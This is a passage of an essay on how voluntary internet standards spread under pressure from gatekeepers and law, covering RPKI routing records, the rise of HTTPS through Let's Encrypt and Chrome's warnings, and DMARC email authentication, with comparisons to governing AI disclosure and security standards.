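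They expected that bundling, subsidised software and a US government requirement for its own agencies would together make DNSSEC widespread, though they did not predict how quickly. In *When can bundling help adoption of network technologies or services?*, Weber, Guérin and de Oliveira later mentioned DNSSEC and IPv6 as technologies that had been slow to catch on, and also considered bundling as a remedy for standards that cost more than they are worth while few people use them.

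Ranking rewards depend on a gatekeeper, such as a search engine or social media platform, that can show compliant content a little higher. It can do this while adoption is still low without driving holdouts away. Moving one page up moves another down, so the reward is also a mild penalty for everyone else. The reward has no effect on people who don't need the platform's audience, such as someone sending a faked image directly to a victim.

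Harsher penalties include a browser warning visitors about a website or a mailbox provider rejecting a message. The holdout may then lose most of its audience, but the gatekeeper also loses something, as a platform would under default deny if few photographs were signed. This is Bob's problem on a much larger scale, so the gatekeeper can't freely choose *p*. Severe penalties become practical only when adoption is already high, so something else usually has to get adoption started.

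A gatekeeper can also apply a severe penalty to only one group. Visa and Mastercard had strong leverage over online merchants but none over sites that sold nothing. They required merchants to use HTTPS, which became widespread among merchants and financial institutions but not among other websites. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 of the certificates that HTTPS requires in total, compared with 40 million registered names in the .com domain alone.

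Law doesn't depend on a gatekeeper's interests, and a holdout can't avoid it by moving to another platform. A universal requirement can work very quickly if someone can enforce it. TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, replaced its predecessor this way on 1 January 1983, when the network was small enough for one government agency to control. By 2006, Ozment and Schechter had ruled out a global mandate for DNSSEC, partly because the US government could not impose one on other countries. They thought governments could still set rules for their own agencies and suppliers, and for regulated businesses such as banks.

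*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares these kinds of pressure for a standard for how AI developers protect their systems against theft and misuse. It studies seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, whose founders believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. For AI, it rates likely compliance as high under a government mandate, medium if the standard is a condition for selling to the federal government, medium-low for an industry-run certificate, and low for self-regulation. These ratings are judgements, since none of the four schemes existed to be measured, but their order fits the model. The penalty for ignoring an industry certificate is mostly damage to a company's reputation.

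### A standard that spread without penalties for users

Internet routing security is a useful comparison because nobody can penalise users directly. Networks tell one another which internet addresses they can deliver traffic to, and a network that makes a false claim can divert other people's traffic. Under a standard called RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks can then discard announcements that contradict the record. Browsers don't warn visitors when a website's addresses have no record.

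In 2003 the US government named routing as one of three parts of the internet that needed securing, but the share of ordinary (IPv4) routes with a valid record passed one half only around 2024. By early 2026, 60.3% of routes worldwide had a valid record, 37.7% had none and 2.0% contradicted one, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026) quotes a different count that reached 67.4% in June. A single push can make a large difference. Kentik, a network monitoring company, reports that a surge of new Chinese records in 2026 raised coverage in the Asia-Pacific region from 55% to 77%.

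The companies that run the largest backbone networks are gatekeepers of a sort for routing. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* gives them most of the credit for stopping invalid routes from spreading far. But they reject only routes that contradict a record and still carry routes that have none. Refusing those too would have cut off more than a third of all routes in early 2026. A network that publishes no record therefore stays connected and only misses out on protection. In *Routing Security Update*, Gorman (2026) reports that the people involved attribute the growth in records to continued education and outreach, as well as requirements from service providers.

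This is some evidence against premise 2, the claim that pressure from a few gatekeepers was decisive. A voluntary standard passed 60% coverage without anyone warning users or refusing networks that ignored it. However, that took about two decades, and the record is a credential that protects its owner's addresses, whereas an AI disclosure label gives its bearer no comparable protection. This coverage also doesn't make routing secure, because the record confirms only where a route starts, and someone can still falsify its path. A newer record helps with that, but APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found it in use for only about 0.5% of networks. Some registries had barely begun to offer it.

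### Is it still voluntary?

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for governing AI mainly through private standards. They compare this approach with what real governments can do, and don't claim it is ideal. If a regulator chooses a poor technical rule, everyone has to follow it until the regulator changes it, whereas private standards can compete. Wi-Fi became the usual way to connect devices to a local network because it was faster and had a longer range than Bluetooth, which many people had once expected to win. Private standards can also draw on the expertise of the people who build the technology, change more quickly than laws, and apply across borders.

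Wi-Fi is a favourable example because a device maker that adopts it benefits immediately: its products work with everyone else's equipment. Mueller and Yoo concede that some AI standards, such as those for reducing bias, will cost companies money without bringing any immediate benefit. They expect companies to adopt these anyway for fear of stricter regulation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Following a recognised standard may also help a company show in court that it took reasonable care.

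In the model, all of these add to *p*, and two of them come from the state. Mueller and Yoo's private system still needs courts and a government that could credibly step in. It also works best on companies with a reputation and money to lose. Someone who anonymously publishes a modified open-weight model has little reputation to protect and is hard to sue.

Critics can object that adoption under this kind of pressure isn't voluntary in any ordinary sense. A shop that will lose card payments unless it installs HTTPS can refuse only by giving up most of its online sales. Ozment and Schechter describe the card companies' rule as an "industry-imposed" mandate. Anderson and Baqer argue in *Reconciling Multiple Objectives* that security protocols determine who has power over whom, and that a protocol can be adopted because one interest has defeated another. A dominant company might promote a standard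 because it makes people safer, because it handicaps a competitor, or both, and the people who have to comply usually have no say in the decision.

The card companies' rule is voluntary by the definition used so far, because no law requires it. But that definition depends on who applies the pressure, not on how strong it is. A publisher can reasonably turn down a platform's offer of a slightly better ranking, but if every large platform refuses unmarked files, the publisher has about as much choice as under a law, and fewer ways to appeal. Mitch and colleagues describe an arrangement in between, a "voluntary but binding" certificate. Companies decide whether to join, and those that do accept audits and can lose the certificate.

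The objection changes what the hopeful argument is about, but it doesn't show that gatekeeper pressure fails or is worse than legislation. If premise 2 is right, the history of the internet is evidence for private regulation by a few powerful companies, and much weaker evidence of what thousands of websites or AI developers will do voluntarily. In such a system, the gatekeepers have the most freedom to choose. No law made the card companies impose their rule, and they could have dropped it if they had lost too many customers over it.

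## How HTTPS came to cover almost all web browsing

The card companies' rule made online shops encrypt, but most other websites still did not use HTTPS. In 2015, about twenty years after HTTPS was invented, browsers still loaded most pages unencrypted. By around 2020, they loaded nearly all pages over HTTPS. If any episode supports premises 1 and 2 of the hopeful argument, this one should.

### What HTTPS proves

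HTTPS keeps outsiders on the network from reading or altering a page or impersonating the site. An eavesdropper may still see which site someone is visiting and roughly how much data it sends, as *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) points out. HTTPS also doesn't protect against a site that is itself insecure.

An ordinary certificate shows only that its owner controls the domain name. Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue certificates, also sell more expensive ones for which they check the owner's legal identity. Browsers used to display these differently, but *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) cites research that found visitors didn't notice or understand the difference. By 2019 the main browsers had dropped the special display or were about to.

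### Two decades of limited use

Netscape developed the encryption behind HTTPS in the mid-1990s. According to *History of HTTPS Usage* (2018), the aim was to let people shop online without exposing their card numbers. Netscape made both a web browser and server software, so it could support the new protocol at both ends of a connection without waiting for anyone else.

Most sites that didn't take payments or passwords had little reason to use HTTPS. In 2015 the five largest commercial certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain name. Aas and colleagues report that installing it often took an administrator more than an hour, and the owner had to do it again every year or so. About a fifth of certificates expired before anyone renewed them, which could make browsers show visitors an alarming error and leave the owner worse off than if they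 had never tried HTTPS.

A few large services encrypted everything anyway, including Gmail from 2010 and Twitter from 2012. In 2013, leaked documents revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) describes an "encryption rush" among technology companies afterwards. Google encrypted the links between its data centres, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, formally classed pervasive monitoring as an attack. But in 2014 Firefox still loaded under 30% of pages over HTTPS, according to *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, 2025).

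### The rise, as two browsers measured it

The table shows the share of page loads that used HTTPS. The Chrome figures come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* (Chromium Blog, 2016) and *Say "yes" to HTTPS* (Schechter, 2017). The Firefox figures come from Kerschbaumer and colleagues, Threatpost, *EFF Applauds 'Massive Change' to HTTPS* (Slashdot) and *Let's Encrypt Hits One Billion Certificate Milestone* (Infosecurity Magazine).

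| Date | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | under 30% |
| 2015 | about 30–45% | – |
| Winter of 2016–17 | over 50% on desktop | 50% |
| Late 2017 | 64% on Android, over 75% on Mac | 66% |
| 2020 | about 95–99% | 81% |
| End of 2024 | little change | over 80% |

The two browsers seem to disagree by about 15 points from 2020 onwards. Most of this gap probably comes from how they count.

In February 2017, Felt and colleagues at Google, Mozilla and Cisco compared how Chrome and Firefox measured HTTPS use. Both browsers recorded whether each newly loaded page used HTTPS, but Firefox mostly ignored pages it had stored from an earlier visit, and Chrome left out PDFs and other files that aren't web pages. Chrome collected the data unless users opted out, while Firefox collected it only from the 0.7% of users who had opted in.

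Chrome also kept a broader count, which included moves within a page. Clicking on a friend's name on Facebook, for example, can change the address without loading a new page. Among American Chrome users on Windows, 63% of page loads used HTTPS on the strict count and 77% on the broader one. For the median American Firefox user, the strict count was 67%. The two Chrome counts therefore differed by 14 points, more than the 4-point gap between Chrome and Firefox when the methods were similar.

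Browsing habits affect the measured share of encrypted page loads. Suppose somebody searches on Google, which uses HTTPS, and reads nine unencrypted pages from the results. If they open each result in a new tab, 10% of their page loads are encrypted, but if they click "Back" to return to Google between pages, 50% are.

Kerschbaumer and colleagues at Mozilla say the older Firefox figures are too low because of how the browser counted things like errors and redirects. They built a new measurement and ran it for a month in early 2025, with data from over 140 million users. About 92% of page loads used HTTPS, 2.4% were unencrypted, and the other 5.5% were unencrypted connections to local devices such as home routers. Excluding local devices, HTTPS coverage was about 97%, close to Google's figures for public websites.

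These percentages are shares of page views. The share of websites using HTTPS is lower, because a few popular sites get most of the visits. In Mirian, Thompson and colleagues' *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018), most page views were secure thanks to a minority of popular sites. SIDN's *Browser-side HTTPS support now almost complete* puts HTTPS support at 86% for websites that a survey company had scanned, but only 48% for all names ending in .nl, the Dutch domain that SIDN runs. About 30% of .nl names are parked, meaning they are registered but have no real website.

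### Small rewards

The first incentive for sites to adopt HTTPS came in August 2014, when Google began to favour HTTPS sites in its search results, calling this "a very lightweight signal". The effect may have been too small for large sites to notice. According to the Chromium Blog, the retailer Wayfair and the news site CNET both said their Google rankings and search traffic hardly changed when they moved to HTTPS. These reports were good publicity for HTTPS, because many site owners feared that moving would reduce their search traffic or advertising income. The *Washington Post* also found no material effect on its revenue from Google's ad exchange.

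Browser makers also began to reserve some features for encrypted pages, including push notifications and service workers, which let a website work offline. In April 2016 Chrome stopped unencrypted pages from asking for a user's location. Felt and colleagues think that wanting these features helped persuade top websites to switch. A small site that only published text did not need them.

### Free certificates

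Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, opened to the public on 3 December 2015. People from Mozilla, the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had founded it to make certificates free and automatic. A program on the website's server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the domain, installs the certificate and renews it. The certificates last 90 days, partly to encourage owners to automate renewal. When the service opened, browsers used HTTPS for less than 40% of page loads, according to Let's Encrypt (2017).

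Let's Encrypt probably needed automation as well as free certificates to spread so widely. Another company, StartCom, had given free certificates to non-commercial sites since 2011, but Aas and colleagues write that nobody before Let's Encrypt had combined free certificates with full automation. The combination mattered most to companies that host other people's websites. A hosting company could now encrypt a million customers' sites with one change to its systems, without asking any customer to fill in a form or pay.

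Several hosting companies adopted Let's Encrypt quickly. By September 2016, according to Aertsen and colleagues, about 4.3 million domains had Let's Encrypt certificates, and Automattic (which runs WordPress.com), OVH and Shopify together hosted 47% of them. Later, about 200 hosting providers built Let's Encrypt into their services.

Existing browsers also accepted Let's Encrypt's certificates from the start, because an established certificate authority, IdenTrust, vouched for it. Aas and colleagues contrast this with DANE, a 2012 standard for publishing a site's keys through DNSSEC. Neither site owners nor browser makers had a reason to adopt DANE until the other group did. By 2019, no major browser supported it and essentially no servers used it.

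By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates, and it had spent only about $3 million in 2018. Some of its support came from browser makers, as Mozilla staff helped to start the project and Google's Chrome team sponsored it. These gatekeepers were lowering the cost of adopting HTTPS while preparing to penalise sites that did not switch.

### Warnings that spread with coverage

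For most of the web's history, browsers showed a lock on encrypted pages and no warning on unencrypted ones, even though they showed an error message for sites with faulty certificates. In December 2014 Chrome's security team proposed to reverse this gradually. Chromium's *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure* preserves the plan, which suggested three thresholds for discussion. Browsers would mark unencrypted pages as dubious when 65% of browsing was secure and as insecure at 75%, then stop marking secure pages at 85%.

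In *Proposal*, a mailing-list discussion of the plan, Chew (2014) of Mozilla pointed out that the mark would appear on 42% of page loads in Chrome or 67% in Firefox. Chew attributed the difference to how the browsers counted moves within a page. Chew thought such a common warning would change nothing, and wanted to wait until the figure was below 5%, preferably below 1%.

Chrome's developers chose a middle way. They started with the pages where an eavesdropper could do most damage, which also kept the number of warnings down:

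| Date | Change in Chrome |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | "Not secure" label on unencrypted pages that ask for passwords or card details |
| October 2017 | Label also appears when someone types anything into an unencrypted page, and on all unencrypted pages in private browsing |
| July 2018 | Label on all unencrypted pages |
| September 2018 | First step in removing the "Secure" label from encrypted pages |
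| October 2018 | Label turns red when someone types into an unencrypted page |

People learn to ignore a warning they see all the time, and a browser that constantly warns about ordinary websites annoys its users, who can switch to another one. Both problems shrink as HTTPS coverage grows, so the browser can impose a harsher penalty, as a gatekeeper can in the model of outside pressure, and its warnings become more informative. East Asia was particularly difficult because coverage there was low. In February 2017, 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS in the US, but only 36% did in Japan and 29% in South Korea, so a warning on every unencrypted page would have appeared on most page loads in those two countries.

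In September 2018, Chrome began the last part of the reversal, gradually removing the marks from secure pages. *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* (Chromium Blog, 2018) explained that users should expect the web to be safe by default and get a warning only if something was wrong. A missing lock had meant little when most honest sites had none, but by 2018 so many sites used HTTPS that Chrome could treat those without it as exceptions.

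Chrome's developers took much longer to take the next step. In 2021 the browser began trying HTTPS first for addresses that people typed in, according to Decipher's *Google Chrome to Enable HTTPS Default Browsing* (2025). In 2022 it added an optional setting that asked for permission before opening any unencrypted site. Few people look for such settings. Kerschbaumer and colleagues report that only about two million Firefox users ever turned on a similar mode, and that about a third of them turned it off again.

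In October 2026 Google switched the setting on for everyone. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues explain why in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026). People often overlook the "Not secure" label, and it appears only after the connection has exposed their data. It never appears when an unencrypted address immediately forwards the visitor to an encrypted one, even though an attacker can intercept the first connection.

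By default, Chrome doesn't ask permission to open insecure addresses that can't get a publicly trusted certificate, such as a home router's address or an internal company page. According to *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026), it asks only once about each site, unless the user stays away for at least two weeks. Users can also switch the warnings off. In an earlier trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. In early data from the full launch, nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and under 1% see three or more. In 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted, the same policy would have made Chrome almost unusable.

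### What caused the rise?

All of this happened within a few years, and most of the evidence comes from people who helped bring it about. Josh Aas, the head of Let's Encrypt, told Threatpost it was "no coincidence" that adoption surged in the month the service launched, though he also gave others some of the credit. Kerschbaumer and colleagues list free certificates, reserved features, search ranking and automatic upgrades to HTTPS, but do not determine which combination drove adoption.

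The effect of Let's Encrypt is the easiest to isolate, because we can see who issued each certificate. Its certificates secured 0.44% of new encrypted connections made by Firefox beta users in March 2017 and 3.7% in September 2019. Over roughly the same period, Firefox's HTTPS page loads rose by about 30 percentage points. Connections and page loads are different measures, but the gap is so large that Let's Encrypt can't have supplied the certificates for most of the growth in encrypted browsing. None of the hundred most popular sites used a Let's Encrypt certificate until July 2019.

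Let's Encrypt did much more for small websites. In January 2019 it had more valid certificates in use than all other certificate authorities combined. But many established sites switched to HTTPS without it. Aas and colleagues followed 141,000 sites that stayed among the top million from 2015 to 2019. The number without encryption fell from about 62,000 to 20,000, and at the end about 30,000 of the 141,000 were using Let's Encrypt. So at least 11,500 of the newly encrypted sites got their certificates elsewhere, though some of those certificates may also have been free.

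Timing helps to separate the effect of hosting companies from that of browser warnings. The three companies had encrypted about two million domains by September 2016, when Chrome's developers had only just announced the first warnings and none had appeared. Hosting companies mostly made the decision for the bloggers and shopkeepers who owned these sites.

The best evidence on the warnings' effect comes from large sites, which could easily afford certificates. The number of top-100 sites using HTTPS by default rose from 24 in February 2016 to 44 in February 2017, or about 1.7 a month. The first warnings appeared only at the end of this period. Schechter reports that the number had reached 71 by October 2017. If Google was counting the same list, the pace had doubled to about 3.4 a month.

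This is suggestive, but there are other possible explanations. Moving a large site takes months, so some sites that finished in the spring must have started before the warnings appeared. They may have been reacting to Chrome's announcement in September 2016, or to their competitors. Felt and colleagues had already predicted in early 2017 that nearly all top sites would switch within a year and a half, partly because laggards would feel pressure to meet a changing industry standard. A control group of visitors whose browser showed no warnings would help, but Firefox introduced similar warnings in the same month as Chrome.

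The warnings can't explain the first half of the rise, because HTTPS coverage in Firefox went from under 30% in 2014 to 50% in January 2017, before they could have had much effect. They also haven't made coverage complete. Chrome has labeled every unencrypted page since July 2018, yet coverage has hardly changed since about 2020.

Fear of surveillance is the hardest cause to isolate, because page-load statistics can't separate the effect of the surveillance scandal from the effects of the policies it inspired. The 2014 figure shows that this fear didn't quickly change what most websites did, but it motivated people who later made the other changes that spread HTTPS. Chrome's 2014 proposal listed NSA spying among its reasons, as did other projects of the time.

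A few large companies can also change a whole country's HTTPS share. Japan and South Korea had much lower adoption than the US, even though browser warnings and free certificates were available in all three, and Felt and colleagues couldn't explain why. Japan's share then rose from 31% to 55% in one year as Yahoo Japan, Rakuten and a few other large sites switched.

The history of HTTPS strongly supports premise 1, but it supports only a looser version of premise 2 than the hopeful argument needs. A few powerful organisations did bring about most of the change. But we can't show that their penalties were decisive, and much of what they did was to make encryption free, automatic or someone else's responsibility. A standard that some people actively want to avoid would have to rely far more on penalties.

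### Who still doesn't use HTTPS?

Thompson and colleagues write that private addresses are by far the largest source of unencrypted connections in Chrome. Millions of home routers share the address 192.168.0.1, so there is no single owner to whom a certificate authority could issue a certificate. Without private addresses, Chrome's HTTPS share rises from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux and from 95% to 98% on Windows. It is over 99% on Android and Mac.

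Some public websites also remain unencrypted. SIDN suspects, without firm statistics, that medium-sized sites are the worst, because small ones usually have a hosting company that handles encryption and the biggest have specialists. Other holdouts include abandoned sites, old servers, and a few operators who object to getting certificates at all. Before the October 2026 change, Google contacted some of the companies that accounted for the most unencrypted connections. Many could easily have switched, but nobody had paid attention to the problem. Often they used an unencrypted address only to forward visitors to an encrypted page.

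Adoption also varies between countries. In early 2025, Firefox used HTTPS for 98% of page loads in Denmark but only 51% in Sudan and 55% in Myanmar. A global figure in the high nineties can include countries where nearly half of page loads are unencrypted.

These holdouts put people at risk. Thompson and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one unencrypted connection to send somebody to a malicious page, and attackers have used this method to break into people's devices. But the attacker must be able to intercept that person's traffic, which usually means being on the same home or office network if the holdout is a router. A website can also protect itself by instructing browsers never to connect to it without encryption, and browsers come with a built-in list of about 106,000 sites that have asked for this. An attacker who changes a link on an unencrypted page can't make the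 browser connect to one of those sites without encryption.

Sites that still don't use HTTPS are mostly just neglected. Somebody who runs a neglected gardening site gains nothing when a stranger intercepts a visitor's connection, and a criminal who runs a fraudulent site has good reasons to encrypt it. By contrast, someone who removes the mark from an AI image may well be doing it to deceive people.

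### Phishing sites use HTTPS too

A phishing site imitates a bank or another trusted company to steal passwords. By 2019, according to some measures that Aas and colleagues cite, more than half of phishing sites used HTTPS. Many had certificates from Let's Encrypt, whose automatic system had issued them even to fake PayPal sites, as Sophos reported.

The certificates were issued correctly, because the criminals controlled those domain names. Encryption stops outsiders from reading a password sent to a fake bank's site, but the criminals running the site still receive it.

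Browser policy may have encouraged phishers to adopt HTTPS. Chrome's first warnings, in January 2017, applied to unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card details, as phishing pages do. Phishers could remove the warning by getting a free certificate. At that time, Chrome also still showed the word "Secure" next to the address of an encrypted page, which visitors could easily take as a judgement on the site itself.

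Critics wanted certificate authorities to refuse suspicious sites. For a while, Let's Encrypt checked Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing certificates, but it stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that a certificate authority can't know what a site will publish later, and that it can only act against a whole domain, even if the only problem is one malicious advertisement. They think dangerous pages are better detected by browsers and search engines, which examine pages' content. Chrome has a separate system that warns users about a phishing page whether or not the site has a certificate.

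The coverage figures measure protection against eavesdroppers, so they correctly count each visit to an encrypted phishing page as a success. But even with nearly complete coverage, visitors could not tell from a secure connection whether whoever ran the site was honest, and removing the "Secure" label was partly an admission of this.

### What a gatekeeper can demand once nearly everyone has adopted

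On 3 December 2026, Google announced that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of a type called P-256 from 15 March 2027 (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). Google wants to speed up its effort to move the web to encryption that quantum computers can't break. A site whose certificate depends on a P-256 key will need a new certificate from an authority that uses a different type of key, or Chrome will show the site's visitors a full-page warning.

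Google gave certificate authorities and website owners 102 days. The 2014 proposal to label unencrypted pages had been a request for comments, and the label did not appear on all of those pages until more than three and a half years later. No law requires the new change, and the websites it affects did not vote on it.

Google can move so fast partly because automation lets many sites replace a certificate with little effort. Websites also can no longer easily go without one. In 2015, an owner who found Chrome's certificate rules too demanding could run the site without a certificate, and visitors would see no warning. In 2027, Chrome will ask new visitors for permission before it opens such a site.

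## Why email authentication spread widely but is often not enforced

Chrome can tell whether a connection to a website is encrypted, so it warns visitors when they are exposed. The big mailbox providers have also used penalties to spread a voluntary standard, but they mostly check whether a sender has published a DMARC record, which can be set to request no action against forged mail. They have required this record from companies that send a lot of email since 2024. Hundreds of thousands of popular domains now have one, but more than half of those domains don't ask receivers to do anything about forged mail.

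### One message, three checks

Suppose a bank, bank.example, emails a statement to a customer called Jones. The message carries two sender addresses. Jones sees the one in the "From" line. Mail servers return undeliverable messages to the other, the envelope address, which most email programs hide.

Under SPF, the bank uses the DNS, the public directory where computers look up domain names, to publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. When a server tries to deliver the statement, Jones's mailbox provider checks whether that server is on the list for the domain in the envelope address.

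With DKIM, the bank's mail server uses a secret key to add a digital signature to the message, and the signature names the bank's domain. Jones's provider fetches the matching public key from the DNS and uses it to check whether that domain signed the message and whether anyone has changed the signed parts since.

Neither SPF nor DKIM on its own verifies the address that Jones reads. A criminal who owns scam.example can use that domain in the envelope, sign the message with its key, and still write bank.example in the "From" line, and the message will pass both checks.

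DMARC closes this gap by requiring "alignment", which means the domain that passed SPF or DKIM must match the domain in the "From" line. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current standard, defines two versions. Strict alignment requires identical domains. Relaxed alignment, which nearly all domain owners use, also accepts another address under the same organisation's domain, such as news.bank.example. A message needs only one aligned pass, from either SPF or DKIM. The criminal's message passes both checks but fails DMARC because neither pass is aligned.

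The bank can say in its DMARC record, a line of text in the DNS, what it thinks of mail that fails:

| Policy | What the domain's owner tells receivers |
|---|---|
| p=none | No preference |
| p=quarantine | Failing mail is suspicious (providers usually put it in the spam folder) |
| p=reject | Failing mail is clearly a misuse of the domain, so refuse it |

Providers can ignore these wishes. The record can also give an address where providers send reports listing the servers that have been sending mail in the bank's name. An owner who follows the usual advice starts at p=none, uses the reports to find and fix legitimate mail that fails, and then moves to a stricter policy.

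A p=reject record serves the same purpose as the secure directory that Ozment and Schechter proposed, because Bob can learn from it that he can reject unauthenticated mail in Alice's name. A p=none record helps Bob little. DNSAI's *From p=none to p=reject* quotes a rule in the specification that receivers must not change how they handle mail because of such a record.

### Why strict policies cost legitimate mail

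Some legitimate mail fails DMARC. Suppose Jones gave the bank an old university address that forwards to Gmail. Gmail receives the statement from the university's server, which isn't on the bank's list, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature normally survives, because the university forwards the message unchanged. But if the bank relied on SPF alone and published p=reject, Jones might never get the statement. Herr and Levine therefore require domains with p=reject to use DKIM too.

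Mailing lists cause more trouble. A list server forwards each message to its subscribers, so SPF for the original sender fails, and many lists also add a footer or a subject tag, which breaks the DKIM signature. If someone posts from a domain whose owner has set p=reject, some subscribers' providers will refuse the message. The list software may then treat those subscribers' addresses as invalid and unsubscribe them.

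Most list software now avoids this by replacing the author's address in the "From" line with one that belongs to the list. Engineers have spent a decade on methods that would keep the author's address, but none is widely used.

Herr and Levine respond with unusually cautious advice for a security standard. Domains whose users might post to mailing lists should not publish p=reject, and those that still want to should first spend at least a month at p=none and another at p=quarantine. Receivers must not reject a message solely because of a p=reject policy, and must treat it as p=quarantine if they have no other information. Herr and Levine add that this advice to receivers is unlikely to change what they do.

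The standard therefore doesn't recommend p=reject for every domain, and a university that stops at p=quarantine may be following its advice exactly. Below, "enforcement" means either p=quarantine or p=reject, as it does in most surveys.

### Slow growth until 2024

SPF got its first official specification in 2006 and DKIM in 2007. DMARC's followed in 2015 as an "informational" document, which has less standing than a formal internet standard, according to EmailKarma's *Preparing Your DMARC Records for DMARCbis*. On 20 May 2026, three new documents replaced it and put DMARC on the path to becoming a full standard, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

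Eight years after the first specification, most domains had no DMARC record. Slavin's *Google & Yahoo's Bulk Sender Mandate* puts adoption at 42.6% in 2023, but doesn't state the total on which that percentage is based. Slavin's company, AutoSPF, sells email authentication services, as do most of the companies that publish statistics on the subject. These companies have a reason to emphasise how many domains are unprotected, although anyone can check the records in the DNS.

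In 2022, Gmail began to require some form of authentication on all mail sent to its users, and the number of unauthenticated messages they received fell by 75%, according to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023). The same announcement introduced much more detailed rules for bulk senders.

### What the mailbox providers demanded

Google and Yahoo announced their rules together in October 2023, to take effect in February 2024. Google defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, counting all addresses under the same main domain. Once a domain reaches that threshold, Google permanently treats it as a bulk sender. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* asks bulk senders to use both SPF and DKIM, align at least one with the "From" line, and publish a DMARC record. It also asks them to let people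 unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click and to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%.

According to Slavin, enforcement began with temporary errors on a small share of non-compliant senders' mail, and Google started rejecting some of their mail in April 2024.

Microsoft introduced similar rules for Outlook.com, Hotmail and its other consumer services on 5 May 2025. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describes a milder plan, in which non-compliant mail would first go to the junk folder and might later be rejected. But dmarcian, another company in the DMARC business, quotes a later Microsoft decision to reject this mail straight away, partly because neither the sender nor the recipient could tell why a message was in the junk folder.

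In November 2025 Gmail started rejecting more messages, temporarily or permanently. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) pointed out that the requirements had not changed.

Google, Yahoo and Microsoft all accept a DMARC policy of p=none. Google calls it the minimum policy, Slavin reports that Yahoo has the same minimum, and the sample record in Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* is "v=DMARC1; p=none".

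Publication rose quickly. Valimail, another DMARC company, counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. By Slavin's figures, DMARC adoption rose from 42.6% to 53.8% in a year, and the number of domains adopting it each month doubled from 55,000 to 110,000. These counts clearly use different samples, since 110,000 a month is far below Valimail's pace. Publication jumped around the date that two gatekeepers had set, so the cause is easier to identify than it was for HTTPS, where free certificates, search ranking and browser warnings all arrived within a few years.

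### How many domains enforce DMARC in 2026?

*Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) reports daily scans of the DNS records of the million most popular domains. In July 2026, 458,467 of them published a DMARC record, and 46.9% of those enforced it, which is about 215,000 domains, or a little over a fifth of the million. Among domains with a record, the share enforcing it had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days.

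The most common record, on 58,064 domains, consists of the version number and p=none. Another 32,682 domains have the same record without the final semicolon. Together these are a fifth of all domains that publish a record. Because their records contain no address for reports, the owners don't learn who is sending mail in their name. Berezin thinks people copied these records to satisfy a checklist and never looked at them again.

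Other surveys give very different figures. *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (Chenard, 2026), which the Internet Society hosts, reports a scan of the top 100,000 web domains by Palisade, a DMARC company that Chenard runs. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers a list of 5.5 million domains. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

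| Survey | Domains scanned | Publish DMARC | Publishers that enforce | All domains that enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chenard, August 2026 | 99,300 | 58.1% | 64.0% | 37% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | about 1 million | 46% | 46.9% | 22% |
| DMARCguard, February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 42.0% | 13% |

Somebody could truthfully say that 64% of domains with DMARC enforce it or that 13% of domains do, and both would be describing 2026.

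Most of the difference comes from how far down the popularity list each survey goes. Popular domains tend to belong to organisations with technical staff. In DMARCguard's data, 62.5% of the top 10,000 domains publish a record, twice the rate for the full list.

The surveys also define enforcement slightly differently. The old specification let a domain owner apply a strict policy to only a percentage of failing messages, such as 25%, and Berezin counts a domain as enforcing only if its policy applies to all of them. The May 2026 standard dropped the percentage option.

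All three lists rank websites, not email senders, and include many domains that never send email. About 659,000 of Berezin's million domains have a server for incoming mail. If every domain with a DMARC record were among them, 70% of domains that use email would publish a record, compared with 46% of all domains. The true figure is somewhat lower because domains without email can also publish a record, and have good reason to, since criminals can forge their names too.

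Coverage can be far higher when measured by message than by domain, because a few large senders produce much of the world's email. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that about 89% of messages passed DMARC between July and September. But the pass rate also depends on the sample. According to DMARCPulse's *Why 46% of All Emails Fail DMARC* (2026), the security company Cloudflare found that nearly 46% of 450 million emails failed. DMARCPulse attributes much of this to honest senders with faulty settings.

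None of the message figures measures enforcement. Any number of messages from a domain can pass DMARC while its policy is p=none, which means the owner has not asked receivers to quarantine or reject forgeries.

### Google's 265 billion messages

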